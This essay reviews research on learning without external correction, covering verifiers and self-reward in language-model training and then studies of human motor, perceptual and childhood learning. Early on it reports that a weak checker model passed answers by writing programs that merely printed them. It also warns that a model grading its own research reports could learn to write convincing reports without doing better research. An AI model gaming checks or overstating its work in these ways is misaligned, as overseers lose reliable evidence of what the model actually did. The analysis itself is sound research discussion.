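A weak checker can lower accuracy. With a checker of only 0.5 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 14.3% across the three benchmarks, compared with 15.7% for plain voting. This checker often wrote a program that simply printed the rollout's answer. The program ran without errors and its output matched, so the rollout passed even though the program had calculated nothing. An outside tool reduces the competence a model needs, but the model still has to turn the question into something the tool can test.

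A separate check helped most clearly on logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A second model translated each solution into logical constraints, and a program called Z3 tested whether they were consistent. Plain majority-vote training reduced a small Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with the check raised it to 78.5%.

### The cost of passing a wrong answer

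In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (July 2026), Zhou, Jiang and colleagues measured how accurate a filter needs to be, using programming problems with hidden tests. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 300 known solutions, after which it solved 20.4% of the test problems. They then had it write many more programs, ran the tests, and built training sets of 1,300 programs with different shares of correct ones. Every set included the known solutions.

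| Share of the programs that were correct | Gain on 470 new problems (points) | Gain if exactly proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to the filter's precision, the share of the programs it kept that were correct. In a related run, training on programs that were valid Python but failed at least one test produced no gain. This is hard to reconcile with Apple's improvement from training on near-gibberish, unless the unusual sampling produced most of that improvement.

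Rejecting correct programs did much less harm than accepting wrong ones. When Zhou and colleagues hid three quarters of the correct programs for each problem but kept the training set the same size, the result changed by only 0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the set with wrong programs lowered it by 1.6 points. Correct programs are largely interchangeable for training, so a strict filter can reject many of them if enough remain. Writing four times as many programs added 1.6 points when programs had to pass every test, and made no measurable difference when the filter chose programs that passed at least half of the tests but not all.

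This advice does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where a correct answer that fails the check earns a low reward, so training pushes the model away from it. When the researchers marked a quarter of correct programs as wrong, 60.8% of the programs the model wrote during training were correct, compared with 69.6% with a perfect check. It was unclear whether, on new problems, rejecting correct answers also did more harm than passing wrong ones.

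Zhou and colleagues used a much rougher check for a harder task, writing a complete video game from a one-paragraph description. A game passed if the game engine could start it without errors. They added the passing games to 111 reference games, retrained the model from its original state and repeated the cycle. After three rounds, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on new types of game rose from 8.8% to 42.2%. A looser check, which only opened the project and ignored most errors, accepted 887 of 888 games, though only 73 started without errors. One round of training with that check did not improve the model.

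A game can start without following its description. A separate model, which played no part in training, judged whether each game did. The number that both started and followed the description rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100, a much smaller increase than in the number that started. If the samples are comparable, the share of starting games that followed their descriptions fell from about 57% to 34%.

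### Graded proofs and formal proofs

Most checks on mathematics cover only the final answer, so they don't work for problems that ask for a proof. Shao, Luo and colleagues built DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to handle proofs. They first had mathematical experts score model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a verifier to predict those scores and describe any flaws. The system is therefore better evidence that models can learn to grade from people than that they can reward themselves accurately without ground truth, which is what He and colleagues cite it for.

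A verifier can give a bad proof the right score but invent the flaws it reports. The experts therefore also rated the verifier's criticisms, and a second model learned from these ratings to judge whether the flaws were real. The verifier's scores then served as rewards for a model that wrote proofs. As the proofs became harder to grade, the team ran the verifier many times on each one and used the second model to confirm its objections. In the last two rounds of training, labels produced this way replaced human grading entirely. Human grading was still essential at the start, much as AlphaFold learned to estimate its own accuracy from real protein structures before it relied on those estimates.

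A formal proof checker needs no such training. Lean is a programming language in which a proof is a sequence of steps that a small, fixed program can verify, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the proof sounds. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines Lean with voting. A separate system translates the question and the rollouts' most common answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it. If Lean accepts the proof, every rollout with that answer earns a reward of 1. In tests with three models, this method did better in mathematics than other methods without an answer key and about as well as training on correct answers.

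If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is true. Failing to find a proof is much less informative, because the answer may be wrong, the translation may have failed, or the search may have ended too soon. Chen and colleagues call this outcome inconclusive, but their method still penalises the majority answer and favours the others. Suppose five of ten rollouts give the unproved majority answer, three give a second answer and two give a third. With the method's penalty setting at 1, the rewards are −0.25 for the majority answer, 0.30 for the second and 0.175 for the third.

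This should help to break up a false majority, but it also penalizes a correct answer that the system couldn't prove. Such mistakes are likely to be most common on hard problems, where proofs are difficult to find, and experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that they matter in reinforcement learning.

A successful proof can also support a wrong answer if the translation is wrong. Suppose a question asks for the smallest number with some property, but the formal statement says only that 12 has the property. Lean could accept a proof of that statement even if 10 also has the property. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a faithful translation. Lean cannot check whether the translation is faithful because it is not given the original question.

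### Research results and the claims about them

In research mathematics, a formal proof can settle whether a result is true even when nobody yet knows the answer, but not whether the result is new, important, or fairly described in the accompanying explanation. Most other research has no such check even for the main claim.

Suppose a researcher asks a model to invent a better method for training AI, run the experiments and write up the results. Anyone can check the method independently by training a network with it and measuring how well the network performs. But that measurement doesn't show whether the comparison was fair, whether the write-up left out failed runs, or whether the method would work on a different network. Someone still has to compare the write-up with the experiments. If the same model made that comparison and its verdict became the reward, it could learn to write more convincing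 reports without doing better research.

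## Laboratory studies of people who practise without correction

Since the 1920s, psychologists have studied uncorrected practice by having volunteers repeat a task without telling them how they did. Many of the later experiments also record how sure people are of each answer, so researchers can see whether accuracy and confidence grow together.

### Drawing lines blindfold

Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist who studied trial-and-error learning, asked volunteers to draw lines of a set length with their eyes closed. One volunteer drew 3,000 lines, aiming for four inches each time. By the end, the lines were no more accurate, and the lengths this person had drawn most often at the start had not become more common.

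Thorndike had proposed a law of exercise, under which repetition alone strengthens a response. Postman (1947) recounts in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect* that Thorndike later gave this law a very minor role and relied on the law of effect. Under that law, a response grows stronger if satisfaction follows it.

Trowbridge and Cason compared several kinds of correction in 1932. Hanover College's *Motor Learning and Knowledge of Results* (2001) describes the task, which was to draw a three-inch line blindfolded. People who got no knowledge of results did not improve. Those who got qualitative knowledge of results, which told them only whether the line was correct, did improve. Those who got quantitative knowledge of results, the direction and size of the error in eighths of an inch, improved most.

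In *Reinforcement Learning in Motor Control*, Barto (2003) calls information from the movement and its consequences intrinsic feedback, and information that a trainer adds extrinsic feedback. Seeing a basketball go through the hoop and feeling a successful movement are both intrinsic feedback. A beginner can see whether the ball went in, but the feel of a throw means little until the player knows which feeling goes with success. A blindfolded learner has only the feel of the movement to learn from.

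Thorndike's later work came close to the idea of a self-assigned reward. He attributed learning to an "O.K. reaction", an unknown process in the nervous system that confirms whatever the learner has just done. According to Postman, Thorndike accepted that this reaction could strengthen connections that were "wrong, irrelevant, and useless". He and his colleagues also found that people repeated a response more often after a meaningless click than after hearing "Wrong". They suggested that people could take the click as a sign of success and so reward themselves. Postman objected that this assumed what it was meant to prove, because the simpler explanation was that hearing "Wrong" had weakened the response.

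Other experiments that Postman reviews suggest that correction matters most for firmly held mistakes. Hearing "Wrong" markedly weakened responses that had appeared early and persisted, but had little effect on responses that were already weak. Hearing "Right" helped weak responses far more than strong ones. Without correction, a learner who is sure of a wrong answer has little reason to doubt it.

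### Correction can build an internal standard

People can practise usefully alone, without correction for every attempt. Jack Adams proposed in 1971 that correction early in practice gives learners a standard they can later use in place of correction.

*Theories of Motor Skills Learning*, a textbook account from Psychology of Learning, compares Adams's theory to a thermostat. If the setting is 72 degrees and the room is at 68, the difference turns the heating on. The setting corresponds to the perceptual trace, a memory of how a correct movement feels. A separate memory, the motor trace, produces the movement. The learner compares the feel of each attempt with the perceptual trace and adjusts the next attempt to reduce the difference.

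Beginners have no perceptual trace, the memory of what a successful attempt feels like, so someone has to tell them which attempts were good. Hanover College's *Theories of Motor Learning* describes people at this stage as unable to judge their own improvement. Each attempt they know was successful adds to the trace. Once it is reliable, they can detect their own errors and can keep improving without knowledge of results.

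According to this theory, a learner can improve without correction only once their ability to recognise a good attempt has passed a threshold. They acquire that ability from outside correction, as AlphaFold did. The theory also implies that someone who stops getting correction too early may base their standard for a good attempt partly on bad ones, and will then feel satisfied when repeating them.

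In *Motor Learning without Knowledge of Results through the Development of a Response Recognition Mechanism* (1976), Karl Newell reported four experiments in which people experienced the sensory consequences of a correct movement, such as its sound, before they practised. They could then learn to produce the movement without anyone telling them their results. This supports Adams's separation of recognising a movement from producing it. But the learners still had ground truth, because the experimenter chose the sound and gave it to them before practice as an example to match.

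The theory has limits even for movement. University of Houston's *Adams' Closed-Loop Theory* notes that researchers tested the theory mostly on slow positioning movements, which do not represent the full range of skills. Animals and people who have lost all sensation from a limb can still move it in various ways, which is hard to explain if every movement depends on comparing sensations with a standard.

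### Learning to notice one's own errors

Frequent correction may stop people from learning to judge their own performance. In *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, part of a project for the US Army, Schmidt and Shapiro (1988) distinguished performance during practice from performance on a later test without feedback. They had in mind skills such as marksmanship, where a soldier in dust or smoke may not see whether a shot hit.

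In one experiment, 48 students moved a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, and tried to finish in exactly 550 milliseconds. Some learned their time after every attempt and others after every third. Those who got less feedback improved more slowly during practice. In a test without feedback two days later, their errors were slightly smaller on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Schmidt and Shapiro drew a stronger conclusion from the project as a whole, that less feedback in practice improved later performance. Some earlier evidence for this is hard to interpret because experimenters gave every group ten reports of their results, so people who got a report on only a tenth of their attempts also practised ten times as much as people who got one after every attempt.

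Schmidt and Shapiro also asked people to estimate their own error before hearing the true one. In the first experiment, this seemed to reduce average error two days later, but only for men, and a second experiment did not convincingly reproduce the benefit. In a third, 78 students tried to make a movement last exactly one second. One group saw the timer immediately. The other two groups waited eight seconds to see it, and one of them had to guess its error during the wait.

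| Practice condition | Variation between attempts two days later, without feedback |
|---|---|
| Saw the time immediately | 167 milliseconds |
| Waited eight seconds | 142 milliseconds |
| Waited and guessed the error | 103 milliseconds |

All three groups had performed about equally well by the end of practice. A learner who sees the result at once does not need to judge the attempt first, and may struggle when the results stop. However, the students in this experiment saw the true time after every guess, so they were practising self-judgement with correction. Even this benefit needs confirmation, given the mixed results of the first two experiments.

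### Seeing better without being told

The evidence that people can learn without correction is stronger for perception. People get better with practice at fine visual judgements, such as which way a faint pattern tilts, and several experiments have found that they improve even when nobody tells them which judgements were right.

Other experiments have found no improvement. *Spatial Frequency Tuning and Transfer of Perceptual Learning for Motion Coherence* (Asher, Romei and Hibbard, 2019) describes a comparison by Herzog and Fahle, who trained six groups on vernier acuity, the ability to see a tiny offset between two lines.

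| What the group heard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Whether each answer was right | All but one person improved significantly |
| Nothing | No significant improvement; most people stayed the same and some got worse |
| Percentage correct after each block of trials | About as much improvement as with feedback on every trial |
| Random feedback on each trial | No learning |
| Feedback on half of the wrong answers | Some improvement, but less than with full feedback |
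| The reverse of the truth | All but one person adapted |

The third group's result is the most surprising. A percentage at the end of a block doesn't show which answers were wrong, but people could still use it to judge whether their general way of looking was working, which they apparently could not do on their own.

Liu and colleagues proposed an explanation for the conflicting results based on Hebbian learning, in which connections between brain cells grow stronger when the cells are active together. This process needs no feedback, but it strengthens the connections behind wrong judgements as well as right ones, so it should be dependable only when most judgements are right. They trained people for six days to see faint patterns in visual noise. Half practised at a difficulty that kept their accuracy high and half at one that kept it low, and in each half some people received feedback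 on every trial while others received none. People needed feedback when their accuracy was low but not when it was high. They also learned without feedback when easy and hard trials were mixed.

This experiment is close to the one needed to test the threshold and visibility claims. The experimenters kept the task the same and set the level of accuracy themselves instead of comparing strong learners with weak ones. The result fits both claims, since unaided practice worked when people were usually right and outside correction made up for low accuracy.

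Easy trials have not reliably helped, however. Seitz and colleagues included easy examples in two visual tasks and found learning only with feedback. Asher and colleagues trained 24 people for ten days to judge the overall direction of moving dots, expecting easy trials to make feedback unnecessary. They found robust learning with feedback and only minimal evidence of learning without it. High accuracy on some trials may be necessary for learning without correction, but these two experiments suggest that it isn't enough for every task.

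### Confidence as a reward in the brain

In *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016) found that people did learn without correction, and proposed that confidence had taken the place of a reward.

The final sample was 29 young women. On each trial, a small striped patch, hidden in visual noise, flashed for a tenth of a second to one side of where the participant was looking. She rated her confidence on a sliding scale, then reported whether the stripes tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. Nobody told her whether she was right. A scanner recorded her brain activity during the main training session.

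The researchers measured each woman's threshold, the contrast at which she got about 80% of the answers right. After training, the women needed less contrast on the orientation they had practised but not on one they hadn't, so general familiarity with the task does not explain the improvement. A difference was still detectable ten weeks later. The average threshold fell modestly during training, from 8.6% contrast to 7.7%.

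Guggenmos and colleagues explain this with a model in which people compare their confidence on each trial, c, with the confidence they have come to expect, c̄. The difference is the confidence prediction error:

δ = c − c̄

Expected confidence then moves towards what the person has just felt, at a learning rate α_c:

c̄ ← c̄ + α_c·δ

If someone expects a confidence of 0.6 and feels 0.8, δ is 0.2. At the study's median learning rate of 0.53, her expected confidence rises to about 0.71, and she has to feel more confident than that in her next judgement for it to count as a success. GRPO, an algorithm used to train language models, similarly compares each reward with an average.

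The same δ changes how strongly visual evidence influences each answer:

w_ij ← w_ij + α_w·δ·E_i·A_j

Here E_i is the strength of the evidence for tilt i in the image, A_j is the activity of the unit that favours answer j, w_ij is the weight of the connection between them, and α_w is another learning rate. The connections that contributed most to a judgement strengthen the most if it was made with more confidence than usual, and weaken if it was made with less. When the researchers fitted the model to the women's answers, the weights linking each tilt to the matching answer rose during training, and those linking it to the opposite answer fell.

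These formulas don't use the correct answer, so a confident mistake strengthens the wrong connections. The rule could still help because the women were right more often when they were more confident. At the lowest confidence levels, they were close to guessing.

The design also gave the women a safeguard that ordinary solitary practice lacks. The computer raised or lowered the contrast according to whether their answers were correct, to hold accuracy near 80%. The women were never told which answers were correct, but these adjustments kept the task at a difficulty where their confidence was a useful guide. In this respect the experiment resembles the high-accuracy condition of Liu and colleagues.

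The brain scans were consistent with confidence acting as a reward. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds when rewards are better or worse than expected, rose when confidence was higher than expected and fell when it was lower. This response was stronger in women who learned more, with a correlation of 0.40 on the left side of the brain, though the correlation of 0.27 on the right could have been chance. The group was small, and the researchers did not block or alter the confidence signal to see whether learning stopped. They also say it remains to be tested whether the signal appears when people don't have to report their confidence.

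### Surer but no more accurate

Members of the same research group then studied the effect of confidence when practice brings no new evidence. In *The value of confidence*, Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues (2022) had 64 people learn the value of unfamiliar symbols. On each trial, participants chose between two symbols, rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and saw how many one-euro coins the chosen symbol's scratch card contained. After 9 to 18 trials, the cards stayed covered for the next 5 to 15, and then the feedback returned. Participants knew they would receive the hidden money at the end.

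People learned with feedback, picking the better symbol 63% of the time in the first phase and 77% in the last. While the cards were covered, their accuracy did not change significantly, but their confidence rose. Some of that increase seems to have lasted, because confidence in the final phase was slightly higher in blocks that had included a stretch of covered cards than in blocks that had not.

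People also tended to become more consistent when the same pair of symbols came up again, though this trend fell just short of statistical significance. The share of people who were perfectly consistent rose from 19% at the second appearance of a pair to 64% at the third. This rise may exaggerate the change, because with so few trials there were probably fewer third appearances, and it is easier to be perfectly consistent over a few choices than over many.

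The best-fitting model multiplied the confidence prediction error by a factor γ, which differed from person to person, and added the result to the value of the chosen symbol:

v ← v + γ·(c − c̄)

If γ is 10, expected confidence is 0.5 and a person chooses a symbol with a confidence of 0.7, the symbol's estimated value rises by two euros, although the person has learned nothing about what it pays. The higher value makes the person more confident the next time they choose that symbol, which raises the value again. This happens whether the person overrates the symbol or rates it accurately. Language models trained on confidence rewards also became more confident in their answers, right or wrong.

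Ptasczynski and colleagues inferred the shift in values from people's choices, but people's own ratings of the symbols do not clearly show it. The researchers expected ratings of the better symbols to rise relative to those of the worse ones while the cards were covered. The difference was in the expected direction but far from significant. They suggest that some ratings were already near the ends of the scale, and in an exploratory analysis the effect was larger after longer stretches without feedback. The model also predicted that accuracy would improve slightly, by at most about one percentage point over ten trials, but it did not. A rival model, in which people simply repeat earlier choices, correctly predicted flat accuracy but not the rise in confidence.

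The shift did not measurably improve or harm people's choices in such a short time, though it seems to have entrenched them a little. Ptasczynski and colleagues raise the possibility that it protected preferences that would otherwise have faded from memory. If so, accuracy would have stayed stable because this benefit offset forgetting. Testing this would require people who forget at the same rate but do not reinforce their own choices.

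The results probably differ from those with the striped patches because each patch contains evidence about its own tilt, which a person can learn to use better. When a scratch card stays covered, the person gets no evidence about what a symbol pays, so confidence can only adjust what they believed before the feedback stopped.

### Using confidence and judging it well

In *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals*, Balsdon, Pisauro and Philiastides (2024) looked for signs that people use confidence to learn even when they are often shown whether they were right. Twenty-three people judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. They could then bet on their answer, which doubled the points they would win or lose. They saw the result on half of the trials, and on the rest they saw two question marks and had to infer how they had done.

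The dots became harder to read as the experiment went on, but people's ability to tell left from right did not fall significantly, so they were learning. After seeing that an answer had earned points, they were more likely to repeat it the next time the same direction came up. They were also more likely to repeat an answer they had bet on, even when they never saw the result. A model that learned from confidence on every trial described their behaviour better than models that learned only from the results people saw or used confidence only when there was no result.

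Brain recordings supported the same conclusion. A signal related to confidence reappeared when the result would have been shown. It was associated with the upper part of the striatum, while results that people saw were associated with the lower part. Another region, the external globus pallidus, responded to both, and Balsdon and colleagues suggest that it combines them, though they describe this effect as small.

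People therefore seem to treat a confident answer somewhat like a rewarded one and become more likely to repeat it, which helps only if the answer was right. They were more accurate when they bet, but they saw the true results on half of the trials, so the experiment can't show how much they would have learned from confidence alone.

A person might use confidence to learn without getting better at judging when to be confident. Zizlsperger, Kümmel and Haarmeier (2016) measured the two separately in *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning*. They trained 30 people to identify which of four directions dots were moving in. After each answer, the participant wagered 1 or 10 virtual points on being right.

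| Measure | First session | Last session |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dots that had to move together for accurate answers | 21.6% | 15.5% |
| Share needed for an equivalent level of confidence | 26.2% | 17.9% |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Accuracy and confidence both rose clearly, so people had become better at seeing the motion and were right to be more confident. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well the wagers separated each person's right answers from their wrong ones, measured here as an AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance, so people had not become detectably better at knowing which of their answers to trust.

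In the study by Zizlsperger and colleagues, people who started with better metacognitive sensitivity did not learn more. Initial confidence did not predict learning either, once the researchers had taken initial accuracy into account. These results seem to be only weak evidence against the idea that good self-judgement drives improvement, because the participants didn't need it. Their points total changed after every wager, so they always knew whether they had been right. The researchers acknowledge that confidence might matter much more without that information.

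The strongest predictor of learning was poor accuracy at the start. This is partly because learning was measured as the first score minus the last, so someone who did badly at first through bad luck would seem to improve a lot just by returning to normal. The same problem complicates the best-known research on whether unskilled people can judge their own ability.

### Can the unskilled judge themselves?

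In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic, and asked them to estimate how they compared with their peers. On average, students in the bottom quarter did better than about 12% of their peers but thought they had done better than about 62%. Students in the top quarter tended to underestimate their standing. Kruger and Dunning argued that weak performers both make mistakes and have trouble recognising them, because recognising a correct answer takes the same knowledge as producing one.

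That argument is very close to the reply on LessWrong that a learner needs some competence before self-judgement is useful. However, the pattern of scores, in which the unskilled look far less aware of their own ability, can appear even if nobody has more insight than anyone else. If every student guessed the 60th percentile, whatever their score, the bottom quarter, who average about the 12th, would overestimate themselves by 48 points. The top quarter, who average about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by 28.

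Krueger and Mueller made an objection of this kind in 2002. People tend to rate themselves above average, and when self-ratings are imperfectly correlated with scores, the highest and lowest scorers give themselves ratings closer to the middle than their scores are. Luck adds to this effect, because some people score in the bottom quarter on a bad day and have good reason to rate themselves higher.

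Burson, Larrick and Klayman showed in 2006 that the difficulty of the task also matters. When a task feels hard, people at every level place themselves lower. If everyone in the example guessed the 35th percentile instead, the bottom quarter would be wrong by 23 points and the top quarter by 53, so the top quarter would seem less aware of their own ability. In 2020, Gignac and Zajenkowski compared the measured intelligence of 929 people with their own estimates, using methods designed to avoid these problems. They found little sign that less intelligent people estimated less accurately, and concluded that the effect was mostly a statistical artefact.

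These objections undermine the famous graph, but they leave open whether weak performers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths addressed that question in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence in low performers* (2021). In their model, people start with an expectation of how well they will do, form an impression of whether each answer was right, and combine the two using the rules of probability. Someone whose impressions are unreliable should give them little weight and stay close to the original expectation.

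To illustrate why, the table shows how many answers on a 20-question test would feel right to people with different scores and different abilities to judge their own answers.

| True score | Judges each answer correctly 90% of the time | Judges each answer correctly 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 out of 20 | 5.2 feel right | 9.4 feel right |
| 16 out of 20 | 14.8 feel right | 10.6 feel right |

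A good judge of their own performance can easily tell a score of 4 from a score of 16, but the two feel almost the same to a poor judge. Even a perfectly rational person who judged poorly would therefore have little reason to abandon a hopeful expectation, and could overestimate themselves without being vain.

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths compared two versions of the model, one in which everyone judges their own answers equally well and one in which this ability depends on skill. Both can produce the pattern Kruger and Dunning reported, but the second better fitted the data from large new studies of grammar and logical reasoning, so low performers did seem less able to tell when they were right. This supports the link between competence and self-judgement but doesn't show a sharp threshold, since judgement can improve gradually with skill.

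In their last study, Kruger and Dunning had also tried to change competence directly, by giving some students a short lesson in logic after a test. After the lesson, students who had done badly were better at identifying which of their original answers were right, and they lowered their opinion of how they had done. The training on moving dots had produced no clear improvement of this kind. A rule of logic that helps a student solve a problem can also be used to check the solution, but practice at seeing faint motion gives people no separate way to check what they saw.

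## Studies of children: when failure can be seen

The LessWrong commenter who defended self-judgement in 2022 assumed that children learn to stack blocks because they can see a tower fall. Research on toddlers partly supports this. But slightly older children, asked to balance a block on a narrow bar, sometimes watch it fall repeatedly without changing their method, because they blame the block.

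### Building a tower

Children start putting one object on top of another at about 12 to 15 months. They need no prompting, though an adult can demonstrate, according to FPG Child Development Institute's *North Carolina Early Learning and Development Progressions*. Keen (2011), in *The Development of Problem Solving in Young Children*, reports that the average tower is around three blocks high at 17 months and six at 23 months.

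Keen's laboratory measured the hand movements of children aged 18 to 21 months, an age when some can build tall towers and others can't yet. Children who stacked four or more blocks reached their top speed about 28% of the way into the movement, compared with 36% for those who stacked two or three. Reaching top speed early leaves more time to slow down before letting go. When the researchers retested some of the children at nearly three, the pattern had reversed. The early builders of tall towers reached top speed later and were moving faster when they released the block. Keen takes this as a sign that they had mastered stacking.

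A toddler who slows down in advance seems to expect that a careless release will topple the tower. Children may well have learned this from earlier falls, but the experiment did not track how they learned it. Keen says it is unknown how much inborn differences or the children's surroundings contributed.

Adults probably help children learn to build with blocks. *The Impact of Individual Differences, Types of Model and Social Settings*, a study of Chinese preschoolers, cites evidence that children build more complex structures if they spend more time with blocks, and that teachers and other children also influence their building. In *Copying a model stack of colored blocks by chimpanzees and humans*, Hayashi, Sekine and colleagues (2009) asked children to stack coloured blocks in the same order as a model. Children began to copy a two-block model at age two, when many can already build much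 taller towers. But matching the order of the colours is harder than imitating stacking, so younger children may still have learned to stack by watching.

The effect of praise is harder to judge. Keen notes that toddlers proudly show their parents a tall tower, so a parent's delight may be part of what they are working for. To measure how much praise matters, researchers would have to praise some children and not others.

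### Seventeen falls an hour

Infants learning to walk also fail visibly. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012) recorded 12- to 19-month-olds during free play. The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls per hour, or about one fall every 139 steps. New walkers fell about as often as experienced crawlers but travelled farther and faster. With more walking experience, infants took more steps and fell less.

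Infants don't seem to need encouragement to practise walking. Adolph told Popular Science that they took about 4,000 steps an hour when their caregiver wasn't playing with them.

Infants react surprisingly little to falls, so falls may not be what drives their improvement in walking. *Walking and falling* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that infants rarely cry after a fall, return to play within two seconds and move around as much as before. They don't avoid the place where they fell, which is sensible because most falls come from weak legs, poor balance or tripping over their own feet.

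To find out how large the penalty for a fall should be, Ossmy and colleagues ran 12,500 simulations of a two-legged robot learning to walk. The robot followed paths that 75 real infants had taken and adjusted 24 settings, such as the size and duration of its steps. It earned rewards for the distance it covered towards each destination. Depending on the simulation, the penalty for a fall was 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 100 times the standard amount.

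The robot walked farthest after training with no penalty for falls, and the shortest distance after training with the largest penalty. The advantage of a low penalty was greater on paths the robot had not practised. Training without a penalty gave the best score even when the researchers subtracted the standard penalty for falls in the final test.

Falls still corrected the robot without a separate penalty, because they took time and it received less reward when it reached a destination late. It could also learn from success, since the reward measured how far it had actually travelled. Infants may likewise learn more from getting across the room than from falling on the way. The simulation cannot establish that they do, but it weakens the assumption that failures have to be unpleasant to be useful.

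Infants can learn from falls that always happen in the same place. In *Learning from falling*, Joh and Adolph (2006) had adults and children aged 15 to 39 months walk into a foam pit with distinctive markings. Children at every age needed several falls to learn to avoid it, though more of the older ones learned from a single fall, as an adult might. When researchers tested younger infants repeatedly between 10½ and 15 months, some learned to avoid the pit and others kept falling into it. The fall was harmless, and the infants who kept falling treated it that way, although they had also learned something.

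A warning may not help a learner who is too inexperienced to use it. In *Decisions at the Brink*, 12-month-olds who had recently begun to walk tried to walk over risky drop-offs on 55% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and 64% when their mothers discouraged them. On the 90-centimetre drop, however, discouragement reduced attempts from 45% to 30%. Experienced crawlers of the same age never attempted a risky drop-off when their mothers discouraged them.

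### The block that should have balanced

The most revealing evidence on visible failure comes from *If you want to get ahead, get a theory* (1974), in which Annette Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder describe an experiment in Geneva. Children tried to balance blocks on a metal bar one centimetre wide, which is harder than stacking cubes. To stack cubes, a child only has to line up their flat faces, but a block on a narrow bar balances at one point along its length, which the child has to find.

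The researchers used several kinds of block, which give different results to a child who always tries the middle.

| Block | Where it balances | What happens at the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly weighted | At its middle | It balances |
| Small block glued off-centre to plywood | Nearer the glued block | It falls, and the child can see why |
| Weight hidden inside one end | Nearer the hidden weight | It falls for no visible reason |
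| "Impossible" block | Nowhere, without a counterweight | It falls |

They tested 44 children, aged four and a half to nine and a half, and saw 23 of them again about a year later. (The paper reports 67 children, but this seems to count those 23 twice.) In the first round, children chose the order in which to try the blocks, then repeated some in an order the experimenter chose. In the second, the experimenter created surprises, for example by asking a child to balance a weighted block in front of an evenly weighted one that looked similar. Two observers recorded what the children did, including their hesitations and corrections.

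Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder also watched five toddlers between 18 and 39 months old play with the blocks. The toddlers put a block on the bar at any point, let go and tried again. The two youngest were soon dropping blocks for the noise, so a fall had become a success for them. The three oldest began pressing hard on the block at the spot above the bar before letting go, but did not try placing the block at a different point.

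Many of the four- to six-year-olds started the same way but changed within a session. As they pressed on the blocks, they discovered that the blocks had properties of their own and began to explore them lengthwise, widthwise and on end. For a long time, they still tried only one point of contact in each position. They often kept exploring after a block had balanced, as though they had become more interested in learning about the block than in the task.

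Children at this stage could balance even the weighted blocks by trial and error. They could feel a block tipping to one side and move it until the pull stopped, so the attempt itself gave them information before the block fell.

At around six, many children came to believe that everything balances at its middle. They could now balance an evenly weighted block straight away. But when a block with a hidden weight fell, some put it back at its middle, saw it fall again and dismissed it as impossible to balance. Younger children who had no such theory balanced the same blocks by feel. At about seven or eight, children began to consider how the weight was distributed.

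Small corrections around the middle may not expose the mistake. Suppose a 30-centimetre block weighs 100 grams and has another 100 grams of metal added, centred 2 centimetres from one end. It then balances 6.5 centimetres from the middle. A child who moves the block only a centimetre or two each way will see it fall every time, which seems to confirm that it can't be balanced.

Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder distinguish two ways in which children interpret a result: by whether the block balanced, or by whether it did what their theory predicted. If a weighted block balances away from its middle, the child has succeeded at the task, but the theory has failed. A child who cares only about balancing blocks can learn nothing about weight from this success. A child who is testing the theory can learn even from a block that falls, provided they accept that the fault might lie in the theory and not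 just in the block.

The blocks example from 2022 therefore needs a further condition. A visible failure corrects a learner only if the learner treats it as information about their method. The six-year-olds saw the block fall and understood that they had not balanced it. They still kept their method because they had another explanation for the failure, like the crank who decides that the experiment must be faulty.

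The result also complicates the idea of a minimum competence, because knowing more can make a learner worse at using certain failures, at least for a while. A six-year-old who knows that ordinary blocks balance at their middles knows more about balance than a four-year-old who tries points at random, but the four-year-old may do better with a block that has a hidden weight.

Blaming the block made some sense. A child who has balanced many blocks at their middles has good evidence that blocks balance there, and the exceptions really were trick blocks with metal inside. In their study of young children's understanding of stability, Weber, Reuter and Leuchter (2020) draw on theoretical work holding that children revise an intuitive theory when they meet counterevidence they cannot fit into it. A child can fairly easily dismiss a block with a hidden weight as peculiar, but a block with an obvious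 lump on one end should be harder to dismiss because the child can see what makes it different.

Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder warn against treating these changes as fixed stages. They also had 22 of the children build toy railway circuits, and found that a child might use failure to test a theory in one task but only as a sign to try again in the other. The experiment is limited as a test of what causes learning, because the researchers inferred the children's theories from their actions and chose many of the problems as they went along.

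### What a theory is good for

Experiments with gears suggest that children are better off with a theory, even though a theory can stop them learning from a fall. *Theory Revision and Redescription* (Dixon and Kelley, 2007) describes a computer game in which players aged 8, 12 and 19 saw which way the first gear in a row was turning and had to predict which way the last would turn. After each prediction, the game showed them whether they were right.

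Some players began with a wrong theory, such as that all the gears turn the same way, and others said they were just guessing. The two approaches produced errors at exactly the same rate, but players who had recently used a wrong theory were more likely to discover a correct method, while those who had been guessing were less likely to. A wrong prediction gives someone with a theory a reason to change it, but someone who guesses has no theory to revise.

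The correct method was to imagine how each gear pushes the next. Players who used it were right more than 80% of the time, and many then discovered a shortcut, that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions. Players were more likely to discover the shortcut when they had used the first method accurately and several times in quick succession, and errors did not drive the discovery.

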